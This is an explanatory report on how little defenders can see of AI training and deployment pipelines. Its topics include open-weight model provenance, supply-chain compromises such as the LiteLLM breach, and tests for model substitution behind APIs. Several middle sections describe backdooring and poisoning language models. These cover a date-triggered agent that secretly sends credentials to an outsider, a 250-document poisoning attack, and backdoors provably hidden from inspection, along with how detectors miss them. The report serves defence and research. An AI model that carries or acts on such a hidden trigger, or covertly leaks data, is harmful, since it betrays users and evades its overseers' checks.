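# Limited defender visibility into AI training and deployment infrastructure

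## What an AI pipeline contains and who defends it

Commercial AI systems depend on data, models, software and machines from many different organisations. The people who secure these systems often cannot inspect all of these parts, and sometimes cannot inspect most of them. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) says that defenders increasingly have "little to no visibility" into large parts of the infrastructure that trains or runs an AI. The three work at Intel, and this claim is the starting premise of their method for analysing threats, not a survey finding. Their explanation for it is mostly economic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most companies therefore use ready-made models and datasets, whose makers often keep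 the details of their work to themselves.

A defender is anyone responsible for protecting an AI system: the developer that made the model, the organisation that deploys it, the cloud operator whose machines run it, or a public authority. Visibility is a defender's ability to know what a component is, where it came from and what it is doing. The AI pipeline is all the work from data collection through training and testing to deployment and monitoring.

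### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Most current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. Roughly speaking, each unit multiplies the values it receives by the weights on its connections, adds up the results and passes a new value to the next layer. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds the network examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors in the output.

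Pre-training, the first and largest round of training, gives the model broad knowledge from an enormous collection of text, images or other material. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a particular job. A company can fine-tune a model it did not make if it can get the weights or the maker offers fine-tuning as a service.

### One chatbot, from data to monitoring

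Airbnb, for example, told congressional investigators that its customer-service assistant uses customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, running on servers in the United States (IANS, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI*, 2026). The assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Qwen is open-weight, meaning that Alibaba publishes the weights and anyone can download and modify them. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found that many businesses were experimenting with open-weight models, but that using them was still far from the norm.

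Data collection happens twice. Alibaba gathered the data for Qwen's pre-training, on machines that it owned or rented. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers at this stage take material from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful content and put the rest into a form the model can learn from. Airbnb can see only what Alibaba publishes about that work, because it has no commercial agreement with Alibaba and so no contract under which to ask for more. The company that customises the model carries out the second collection. For a support assistant, the data might be past conversations with customers, which the company holds and can read. Even this data can change without anyone noticing. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that a small change to a routing rule in the software that gathers data can alter the make-up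 of a training set while the sources and the training code stay the same.

Training also has two stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, which some developers rent from computing providers. The developer keeps the settings, interim versions and logs. A company that downloads the finished model can't see these records, and nobody can reconstruct them from the model. Fine-tuning is small enough for the deploying company to do itself, often on rented machines, so it can see the examples, settings and results. One common method leaves the downloaded weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter works properly only with the exact version of the model it was trained on, and Cesarano and Monperrus found no standard software that checks whether the two match.

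A company that downloads a model can see most about it through testing. It can ask the model any question as often as it likes, and nobody can swap the model partway through. But it sees only the answers to the questions it thought to ask. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner in the investigation, the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that the behaviour and security properties of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also observe that, as models and datasets grow, validation increasingly goes to specialists who use their own tools and infrastructure. The company then sees only their report.

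At deployment, the company connects the model to the rest of a product: a chat window, standing instructions that precede each conversation, perhaps a search over help pages, and filters (usually called guardrails) that block or rewrite unsuitable answers. The company wrote or chose most of these and can read them, but if the model runs on a service provider's infrastructure, the provider normally controls the hardware and the lowest layers of software. Airbnb's models run on a US-based provider's infrastructure, according to the committees' report as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

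The deployed model may also differ from the one that was tested. Engineers often store the weights at lower precision to save memory, a step called quantisation. This changes the model's numerical behaviour, but the model keeps the same name. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) lists quantisation as an opportunity for attackers, because academic researchers have built models in which quantisation triggers harmful behaviour.

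Monitoring begins once the assistant is live. The company can log every conversation, but most monitoring tools measure what matters for ordinary software, such as response time and error rate. Both can stay normal while an AI system's answers get worse. Cesarano and Monperrus give the example of a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers. Its answers get worse over two weeks in which engineers re-index the documents, tighten a guardrail and edit the standing instructions, yet the dashboards show no problem. Unless each answer is tagged with the component versions that produced it, the team will struggle to tell which change caused the decline, and it may learn of the problem only when complaints accumulate.

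### Inventory, provenance and telemetry

It helps to divide visibility into three kinds, because a defender can have one without another. *Inventory* is knowledge of which models, datasets, programs and machines the system contains. *Provenance* is the record of where a component came from and what people did to it along the way. *Telemetry* is the logs and measurements that a running system sends to those who monitor it.

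Inventories are less complete than they look. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the House investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models whose computing and operating costs had reached at least $5,000 each. The count is fairly careful, but it leaves out anything cheaper. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a list of installed software shows which AI products are on a laptop but not whether anyone runs them, and it misses AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that need no installer.

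An inventory can be correct and still not show where a model came from. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, released Composer 2 and only later disclosed that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. A customer who adopted Composer 2 before the disclosure could have listed it accurately in an inventory without knowing it was built on Kimi.

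All three kinds came up in September 2026, when the website of the Federal Register, where the US government lists newly proposed regulations, was found to offer a search tool that ran on Qwen. The tool came down at about the time that posts about it appeared on social media, and it was unclear when it had gone up, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). That uncertainty is a gap in the public's inventory. Anupam Chander, a law professor at Georgetown, saw no immediate cybersecurity risk but said that this depended on how the model was trained, which is a matter of provenance. For Senator Mark Warner, the risk depended on whether data had left the government's security boundary for systems that Alibaba controls, which anyone holding the network telemetry could check.

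### Why holding the weights is not enough

A company that downloads a model's weights gains a lot of control, but not necessarily full visibility. It can keep one version for as long as it likes and store customers' data on machines of its choosing. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, made the second point in Bloomberg Tax's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026), saying that Chinese companies "don't have access to any data".

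But weights are hard to read. Suppose a booking site refunds guests who cancel at least 48 hours ahead. In ordinary software, a programmer writes that rule as a line of code, which an auditor can find and check. A chatbot may give guests the same answer without containing any such line, because it learned the rule, or something close to it, from examples. The rule exists only as a pattern spread across the weights, and a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, is about 140 gigabytes of numbers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people can work out what a script or configuration file will do by inspecting it, but can't do the same with a trained model.

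The file gives the company a partial inventory. The company knows which model it has, but the weights don't come with a list of the data used to train them.

To check a model's provenance, the company can compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, and confirm that it received the same file the developer released. The hash doesn't show how the developer made the file. With ordinary software, an outsider can check more by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the two results bit by bit. This fails for models because small variations in how chips schedule and round their calculations compound over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights. A rebuilt model would therefore differ from the original whether or not anyone had tampered with it. Models do memorise part of their training data, and Sanchez Vicarte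 and colleagues note that an attacker can infer things about the data by studying the model's behaviour. A defender could do the same, but would recover only fragments.

Having a model's weights helps most with telemetry, because whoever runs the model can record every intermediate number it computes. Interpretability researchers have methods for interpreting some of these numbers, but nobody can yet use them to explain, in general, why the model answered as it did.

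### Four causes of blindness

Defenders lose sight of components for four different reasons, and what would help against one often does nothing for another.

Sometimes another organisation owns the component. Airbnb, for example, cannot inspect its service provider's servers, so it sees only what the provider agrees to show. Owners can also change a component without asking. One participant interviewed about critical infrastructure for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) complained that vendors "just change stuff" without meeting the customer's security standards.

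Secrecy is a separate matter, since a developer could deny outsiders access to its machines and still publish where its data came from. Cesarano and Monperrus list the reasons developers withhold such information: licences on training data may forbid disclosure, training procedures may be trade secrets, and any disclosure may increase a company's legal liability. Developers are unlikely to set aside these real interests to answer a customer's security questionnaire.

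In other cases, no tool records what the defender needs to see, even though the defender owns the system and nobody is hiding anything. For example, mainstream software for running models does not attach the version tags that would have solved the case of the deteriorating chatbot. Much of the use of open-weight models inside companies also goes unrecorded. The House committees found this use hard to track. One reason is that free downloads produce no invoices, so little of this use appears in spending figures.

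Sometimes there is too much to review. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a representative set of 48 open-source projects that together could build and run an AI system. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies on other packages. Including the packages' own dependencies, the total is 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code. All of it is public, but a reviewer reading a thousand lines an hour would need nearly 200 working years to finish. For every line in the projects the operator chose, almost four more come from packages it did not choose. Training data can be even harder to review, because developers often alter their examples slightly on each pass through the dataset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that saving the altered examples would mean storing a new copy of the dataset on every pass, which would be very expensive and produce more data than anyone could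 analyse. An attacker who tampers with the data at that stage therefore has little need to disguise the changes.

More than one of these causes can apply at once. Alibaba owns the records of Qwen's pre-training and decides how much of them to publish. Even if it published everything, Airbnb could not read it all.

### What each defender can usually see

The example in the table is a chatbot that a company has built on a downloaded model and runs on rented machines. The entries describe the usual arrangement, but a contract or a law can change any of them.

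| Defender | Data collection | Training | Testing | Deployment | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Its own collection and filtering; less about data it buys | Full records of pre-training; nothing of later fine-tuning by others | Its own tests before release | Almost nothing after the download | Only what users report |
| Deploying organisation | Its own fine-tuning data; published notes on the rest | Its own fine-tuning run | Its own tests, plus published scores | Its own software and settings, but not the hardware beneath | Conversations and logs that it chooses to keep |
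| Cloud operator | Storage and traffic volumes for data on its machines | Machines and usage for runs it hosts, seldom their purpose | Machines and usage | Hardware, firmware and network | Load and faults, seldom the content of answers |
| Public authority | Published documents | Published documents and what developers disclose | Its own tests of models it can download or has permission to examine | What companies declare or investigators obtain | Incident reports and answers to inquiries |

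Nobody in the table sees the whole pipeline. The developer knows far more than anyone else about how the model was made, but loses sight of it once someone downloads it. If somebody discovers a flaw in the model a year later, the developer may have no list of the companies to warn.

Public authorities depend most on what companies tell them. The House committees wrote to Airbnb in April 2026 to ask how it used Qwen, and they learned how the three companies in their investigation had integrated Chinese models largely because the companies briefed them, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. Authorities have even less information about models that developers use only internally. Governments and the public generally lack basic visibility into such use, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). In November 2026 the US Treasury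 and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would make companies state on their websites which Chinese models they use, three people told Reuters for *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Such a rule would give the government a partial inventory, because companies can list only the models they know they have and recognise as Chinese. For example, a firm that bought Composer 2 before Anysphere's disclosure would not have known to list it.

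## Models, datasets and software taken from other producers

A third-party component is a model, dataset, library or service that a defender uses but did not make. Many are free to download from public websites, but a defender who has all of a component's files may still know little about how it was made.

### From a repository page to a product

Suppose a hotel chain wants software that sorts guests' reviews into positive and negative. One of its developers finds a suitable classifier on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models. The model's page has a description (called a model card), a download count and labels for details such as the licence, the training datasets and the base model, which is the earlier model from which this one was derived. The uploader fills in the labels and can leave most of them empty.

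The repository also holds the model's files, the largest of which contain the weights. A small text file, usually called config.json, gives the network's dimensions, such as the number of layers and the size of its vocabulary. Some repositories include their own program code.

To load the model, the developer writes a line of code containing its name. Hugging Face's Transformers library then downloads the files, reads config.json, builds an empty network of the right shape and fills in the weights (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*). Unless the developer asks for a particular version, the library fetches the current one, so two installations a month apart can end up with different models. If the repository has its own code, the developer can turn on the trust_remote_code option, and the library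 will run that code on the company's machine.

Next, the company adapts the model. It might fine-tune the classifier on its own reviews, quantise it to save memory, or merge it with another model by averaging their weights. Then it releases the product, often as a container image, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run. Some developers also upload the adapted model to Hugging Face, where it gets its own page and other companies can build on it.

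This process doesn't require anyone to know what data the original classifier was trained on. As with Qwen, the training records stay with the maker. The hotel chain would receive the same kinds of files even if the data contained private messages or examples planted by an attacker.

### How much uploaders disclose

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the labels on Hugging Face models name their training datasets and base models. The study was about software licences, and following a licence from a dataset through a model to an application requires knowing which datasets the model came from. Of the 1,922,385 models listed on 8 August 2025, only 136,890 (7.1%) declared any training dataset, and 568,496 (29.6%) named a base model.

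A blank label doesn't always mean missing information, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to name, and some uploaders describe their data in the model card without filling in the label. Fewer than 8% of the models had received even one "like" from a user. When the researchers kept only the liked models and their ancestors, 152,246 in total, they could link 39,942 of them (about 26%) to an identifiable dataset, either directly or through an ancestor. Models that people notice are therefore better documented, but most still can't be traced to any dataset. The labels are also self-reported, so a model may have been trained on other datasets that the uploader didn't list.

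Records also get lost further down the supply chain. Jewitt and colleagues looked at 2,104 cases in which a public application used a model with complete licence paperwork. The application kept the model's copyright notice in 121 of them.

Classifiers can predict some of the missing history. Ajibode and colleagues found that more than half of the labels for licence and for method of derivation were empty in their sample of 317,133 language models. They trained classifiers to fill the gaps using the settings in config.json and the repository's tags, which raised the number of derivation chains they could follow from 31,795 to 131,788. The new links would help someone draw up an inventory, but they are predictions, and even a correct prediction that a model is a fine-tuned copy of another gives no information about the examples used to tune it.

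*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Only 31.4% of users and 27.9% of publishers traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. About one in twenty of the users invited to the survey took part, and I expect people who care about documentation to be over-represented among them.

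### Flagged models in public code

Security companies scan the models on Hugging Face and publish warnings about risky ones. To study what happens after these warnings, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched GitHub, the main website for sharing source code, for the exact names of the 16,977 models that the security company Protect AI had flagged as of January 2026. The names of 3,757 models (22.1%) appeared in public code, with 21,313 mentions across 5,040 repositories.

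The researchers then examined how programmers load these models, using 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories and leaving out test files. They used software to turn each file into a graph of how data moves through the program, and an algorithm to find recurring structures in the graphs, such as a model's name going straight into a loading function. After removing duplicates, they had 195 patterns. None contained a provenance check, such as comparing the model file's hash with a known value. Some programs tested a condition before loading a model, but only for practical reasons, such as to see whether a copy was already on the disk.

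This method finds common practices, so it would miss a check that one team wrote for itself. It also doesn't cover private code or detect when a company vets models before its programmers get them. The researchers read the programs without running them. They describe their counts as potential exposure and don't claim that anyone exploited it.

A flag means that an automated scanner matched something risky in a model's files, so a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The most-mentioned flagged model is one Hugging Face made for testing software. Another is a multilingual sentiment classifier, much like the one in the hotel example, with more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI flagged it because its file format allows code to run when someone loads the model. Other people have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those have moved to a safer format.

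Still, the warnings often apply to the way people use the models. Nguyen and colleagues checked a smaller group of 289 flagged models to see whether the loading code left open the specific weakness described in the warning. It did in 553 of 554 cases. In 261 of these, the programmer had omitted or switched off a safeguard that the software offered.

### Harmful code and hidden behaviour

Most of these warnings concern code in the model file, which is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Those instructions can call almost any Python function, so a pickle file can start a program on the computer that opens it. A scanner can read the instructions without running them and look for calls that loading a model doesn't require. Scanners catch many harmful files, but Nguyen and colleagues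 cite work by Liu and others showing that carefully disguised code can get past them. A newer format, safetensors, avoids most of the problem because it stores only the weights and a description of them.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A backdoor in the weights consists of numbers like those in any other model file, so there are no suspicious instructions to find. Converting a pickle file to safetensors would remove harmful code but leave the backdoor intact.

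Ordinary testing is unlikely to set off a backdoor's trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an open-weight agent that, when the system date is in 2026, carries out the user's request as usual but also sends login credentials to an outsider. The reply on the screen is the same whether or not the backdoor is active. A company that tested this agent in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong, and the theft would have begun in January. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several short strings scattered through a conversation, and one that fine-tuning sets off.

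### How few poisoned documents are enough

An honest developer can release a backdoored model without knowing it. In data poisoning, an attacker places harmful examples in a model's training data. Much pre-training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker must control a certain percentage of its training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models learn from more data, so this would make them harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

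The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A model that learned this pattern would produce normal text until the trigger appeared, and then gibberish. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful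 attack.

The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size and raised perplexity by more than 200. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

This makes spot checks nearly useless. If the largest model's training documents averaged 1,000 tokens each, there would be about 260 million of them, and a reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have roughly a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. Software could filter out such crude gibberish, but Souly and colleagues cite an attack by Bouaziz and others that teaches a model to give a chosen response to a chosen prompt without the prompt or the response appearing in the training text.

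Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiment shows that a huge dataset cannot be relied on to dilute the poison, but it does not demonstrate a working attack on a finished product. The largest model pre-trained had 13 billion weights, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach. The researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on clean text. Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen material into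 a training set at all, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poison by making the page longer.

### What inspecting the weights can establish

The best-known mathematical work on whether inspecting a model's weights could ever rule out a backdoor is discouraging. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The model does well on all the bank's tests, but the firm has kept a secret key that lets it tell any applicant how to adjust the last digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

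The paper gives two ways to build such a backdoor. One works on any model and uses digital signatures, which computers use to check who sent a message. The firm adds a hidden check to the model that changes its decision only when the application contains a valid signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so a bank that can only submit applications and read the decisions will never find one that triggers the change. This guarantee does not cover a bank that can look inside the model, because it might notice the check.

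The other construction works even then. The firm follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. The bank can inspect the weights, the data and the random numbers, but no test that finishes in a feasible time will distinguish the model from one trained honestly. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve efficiently. It applies only to two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer.

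*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended the idea to a large class of deep networks. Even with unlimited computing time, an inspector could not reliably tell the backdoored model from the clean one. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. That is far from making a chatbot obey a secret command, so neither proof shows that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable. The proofs do show that no inspection method can certify every kind of neural network as clean.

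*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful result for backdoors that arrive through poisoned data. The attacker uses labelled examples to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the attacker's backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires by mistake on 5% of normal inputs, the defender's reconstruction will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fitted this argument. The reconstruction worked when the attack did, and both failed when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

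However, the defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which somebody who has just downloaded a model does not have. Collecting them may well be the hardest part. The result also does not cover attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024, or who tamper with the random numbers, as in the loan example. A dishonest developer or uploader can do both, while an outsider who poisons an honest developer's data can do neither. Which theorem applies therefore depends on who made the model and how, which users do not know for most of the models they download.

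Researchers can find some backdoors in practice. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner needs no prior knowledge of the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor producing a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion weights, and the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context.

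Other methods give an investigator clues to a backdoor without finding its exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt begins with a specially formatted version of the word "deployment". The method put phrases such as "you are now deployed" at the top of its list of suspected triggers. None of them set off the backdoor, but a person reading the list would know to look for a trigger related to deployment.

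Some of the highest detection scores come from easier problems. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy from comparing a model's answers with a safe baseline, but the test covered only one backdoored model. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers used a model's internal activity to separate triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly. They already knew the triggers, which a company checking a downloaded model would not. A positive finding from any of these tools is good reason to reject a model, but a negative one is weak evidence that the model is safe, especially if an attacker tried the same tools before uploading it.

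### A compromised library and a data contractor

Developers also buy data, and much fine-tuning material comes from contractors who hire people to write and grade examples. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate such a contractor. In March 2026, attackers reached Mercor, a large contractor, through a free software library.

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. Its makers distribute it through PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install packages. On 24 March, a group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions there, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hijacks LiteLLM's PyPI Package* reports that the malicious code searched for passwords and keys, and that it ran whenever Python started on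 the machine, even if no program used LiteLLM.

The attackers seem to have got in through Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised five days earlier. Berri AI, the company that maintains LiteLLM, ran Trivy in its automated build process. The company traced the break-in to Trivy, according to VPNCentral's *TeamPCP backdoored LiteLLM on PyPI after the Trivy compromise*. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) called this route likely in an advisory the day after the attack.

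According to a timeline from the security company Integrity360, the first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC and the attack was discovered at 11:48, after a bug made the code start so many copies of itself that it crashed a researcher's computer. Without the bug, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Checking where the package came from would not have helped, because the attackers had published it through LiteLLM's real PyPI account. A list of installed versions would have shown a company afterwards whether it had either of the two malicious ones. Removing the package was not enough. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes advice from the security firm Sonatype to replace every exposed password and key, and in many cases to rebuild the affected machines.

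Mercor recruits specialists in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. Mercor also confirmed that the breach was linked to LiteLLM, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) reports that the exposed material included contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, and that at least seven class-action lawsuits followed.

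It is less clear what the AI developers lost. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) says in its text that the attack exposed training methods, but its headline says only that they were at risk. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. To anticipate the attack, any of the three would have needed to know which libraries its contractor used and which tools the makers of those libraries used to build them.

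The reports describe theft but no tampering with the training data. An intruder with the right passwords could still have tried to alter it, and a few bad examples would have been as hard for a developer that received the files to find as they are in text from the web.

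## Models reached only through a provider's interface

A hosted model runs on a provider's machines, and customers send it requests over the internet through an application programming interface (API). Customers receive only the model's answers, whereas a company that downloads a model also has its files. Developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude do not release the weights, so customers can use these models only through a host. Most users also need a host for the largest open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, because they are too large for most users to run themselves, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing*.

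### One request and its reply

Suppose the hotel chain now wants a hosted model to draft replies to guests' complaints. Its application builds a request containing the model's name, the complaint, the chain's instructions and a few settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. The request may go straight to the provider or through a gateway, a company that forwards requests to one of several providers.

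The provider checks the customer's API key, may screen the request for abuse, and can add its own instructions. A copy of the model on one of the provider's machines then generates the answer one token at a time. The provider may screen the answer before returning it, and usually includes a model name and a token count for billing. It may keep a copy of the exchange, and some of its suppliers may hold data about the customer's account.

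| What the customer cannot observe | What it has to go on |
|---|---|
| Which model version answered | The name in the reply, which the provider fills in |
| Whether the provider compressed the weights | The provider's description, if it gives one |
| Instructions the provider added | Documentation, or odd behaviour in the answers |
| Subcontractors that handle requests or account data | The contract and any list the provider publishes |
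| How long the provider keeps the exchange | A promise, with no way to confirm deletion |
| The provider's own security alerts | Whatever the provider chooses or has to report |

Providers' descriptions of what they serve are often incomplete. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 endpoints on the gateway OpenRouter, each one provider's offering of one of two open-weight models. Ten listings gave no numerical precision, so customers could not tell from them whether the provider had quantised the weights. Six endpoints ignored the temperature set in the request, and two were documented as adding their own instructions.

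### What a customer can record

The hotel chain can log each request and reply that passes through its own application, along with the time, the settings and the model name it received. Some providers also return log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token in its reply, and sometimes the most likely alternatives.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared the log probabilities that eleven providers returned in March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Anyscale, Hugging Face and Google's Vertex AI returned five, and Together.ai and Cohere only one. Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, Mistral and Nebius AI returned none. Many APIs still exposed the top 20 in October 2026, according to Mei and colleagues.

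A customer with its own copy of the model can compare these numbers with the ones its copy produces. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest check that needs only software. But the numbers shift a little when the same model runs on different chips or serving software, and a provider can stop returning them at any time.

### The substitution problem

Providers have a financial reason to swap models, because a smaller or quantised model costs less to run and the customer still pays for the one it requested. A provider might also swap models without meaning to cheat, for example by sending requests to a less busy model when demand is high.

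Let P(y | x) be the probability that the model the customer is paying for gives answer y to prompt x, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the model that actually answers. P and Q are equal for every prompt if the provider is honest, and differ for at least some prompts if it has substituted another model. The customer cannot look up either distribution and can only sample from Q by sending prompts. A single answer is weak evidence of whether P and Q match, because the right model could have given many different answers to the same prompt.

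Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues asked several open-weight models, which could usually name their family or developer but answered direct questions about their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add an instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which made the models' answers much less reliable in the researchers' tests.

### Comparing two sets of answers

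A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source. One set holds answers from a copy of the model that the customer trusts, and the other holds the service's answers to the same prompts. The tester computes a number that measures how different the sets are, then mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and computes the number again. Repeating the shuffle perhaps a thousand times shows how large the number gets by chance. If the original number is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the sources differ. An honest provider will fail this test about 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that a dishonest provider will fail it.

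Gao and colleagues measure the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). They need a way to score how alike two answers are, and a simple one works well: count the positions at which both answers have the same token. Then

MMD² = (average similarity within the trusted set) + (average similarity within the service's set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets).

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but an answer from the trusted copy matches an answer from the service in only 9. Then MMD² is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be near zero.

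In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. The researchers then tried it on 31 endpoints at nine companies, which were serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. All of Perplexity's did, and one of its deviations was about as large as the difference between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that would alter the output: Fireworks AI mentioned a form of caching, and Together.ai mentioned quantisation. (Together.ai, which Liang co-founded, passed every test.)

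### The rank-based uniformity test

The MMD test asks the same question many times, which an alert provider might notice. It could then send the suspicious requests to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt only once and can use ordinary prompts from real conversations. It works like this:

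1. Send a prompt to the service and keep its one answer.
2. Get 100 answers to the same prompt from a trusted local copy of the model.
3. Score all 101 answers by how surprising the local copy finds them. At each token, the local copy lists every possible next token from likeliest to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the positions of the tokens that the answer actually used.
4. Record where the service's answer falls among the other 100, as a number between 0 and 1.
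5. Repeat with about 100 prompts and check whether these numbers are spread evenly.

If the service runs the same model, its answer is another draw from the same source and is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks are uniform over many prompts. If it runs a different model, the ranks tend to cluster, often at the surprising end. A standard test, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far the ranks are from uniform.

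### What the 2025 studies found

In April 2025, Cai and colleagues tested several ways a provider might cheat. They mostly used models they ran themselves and an existing collection of outputs, so their results are about the checks for cheating, not any company's conduct.

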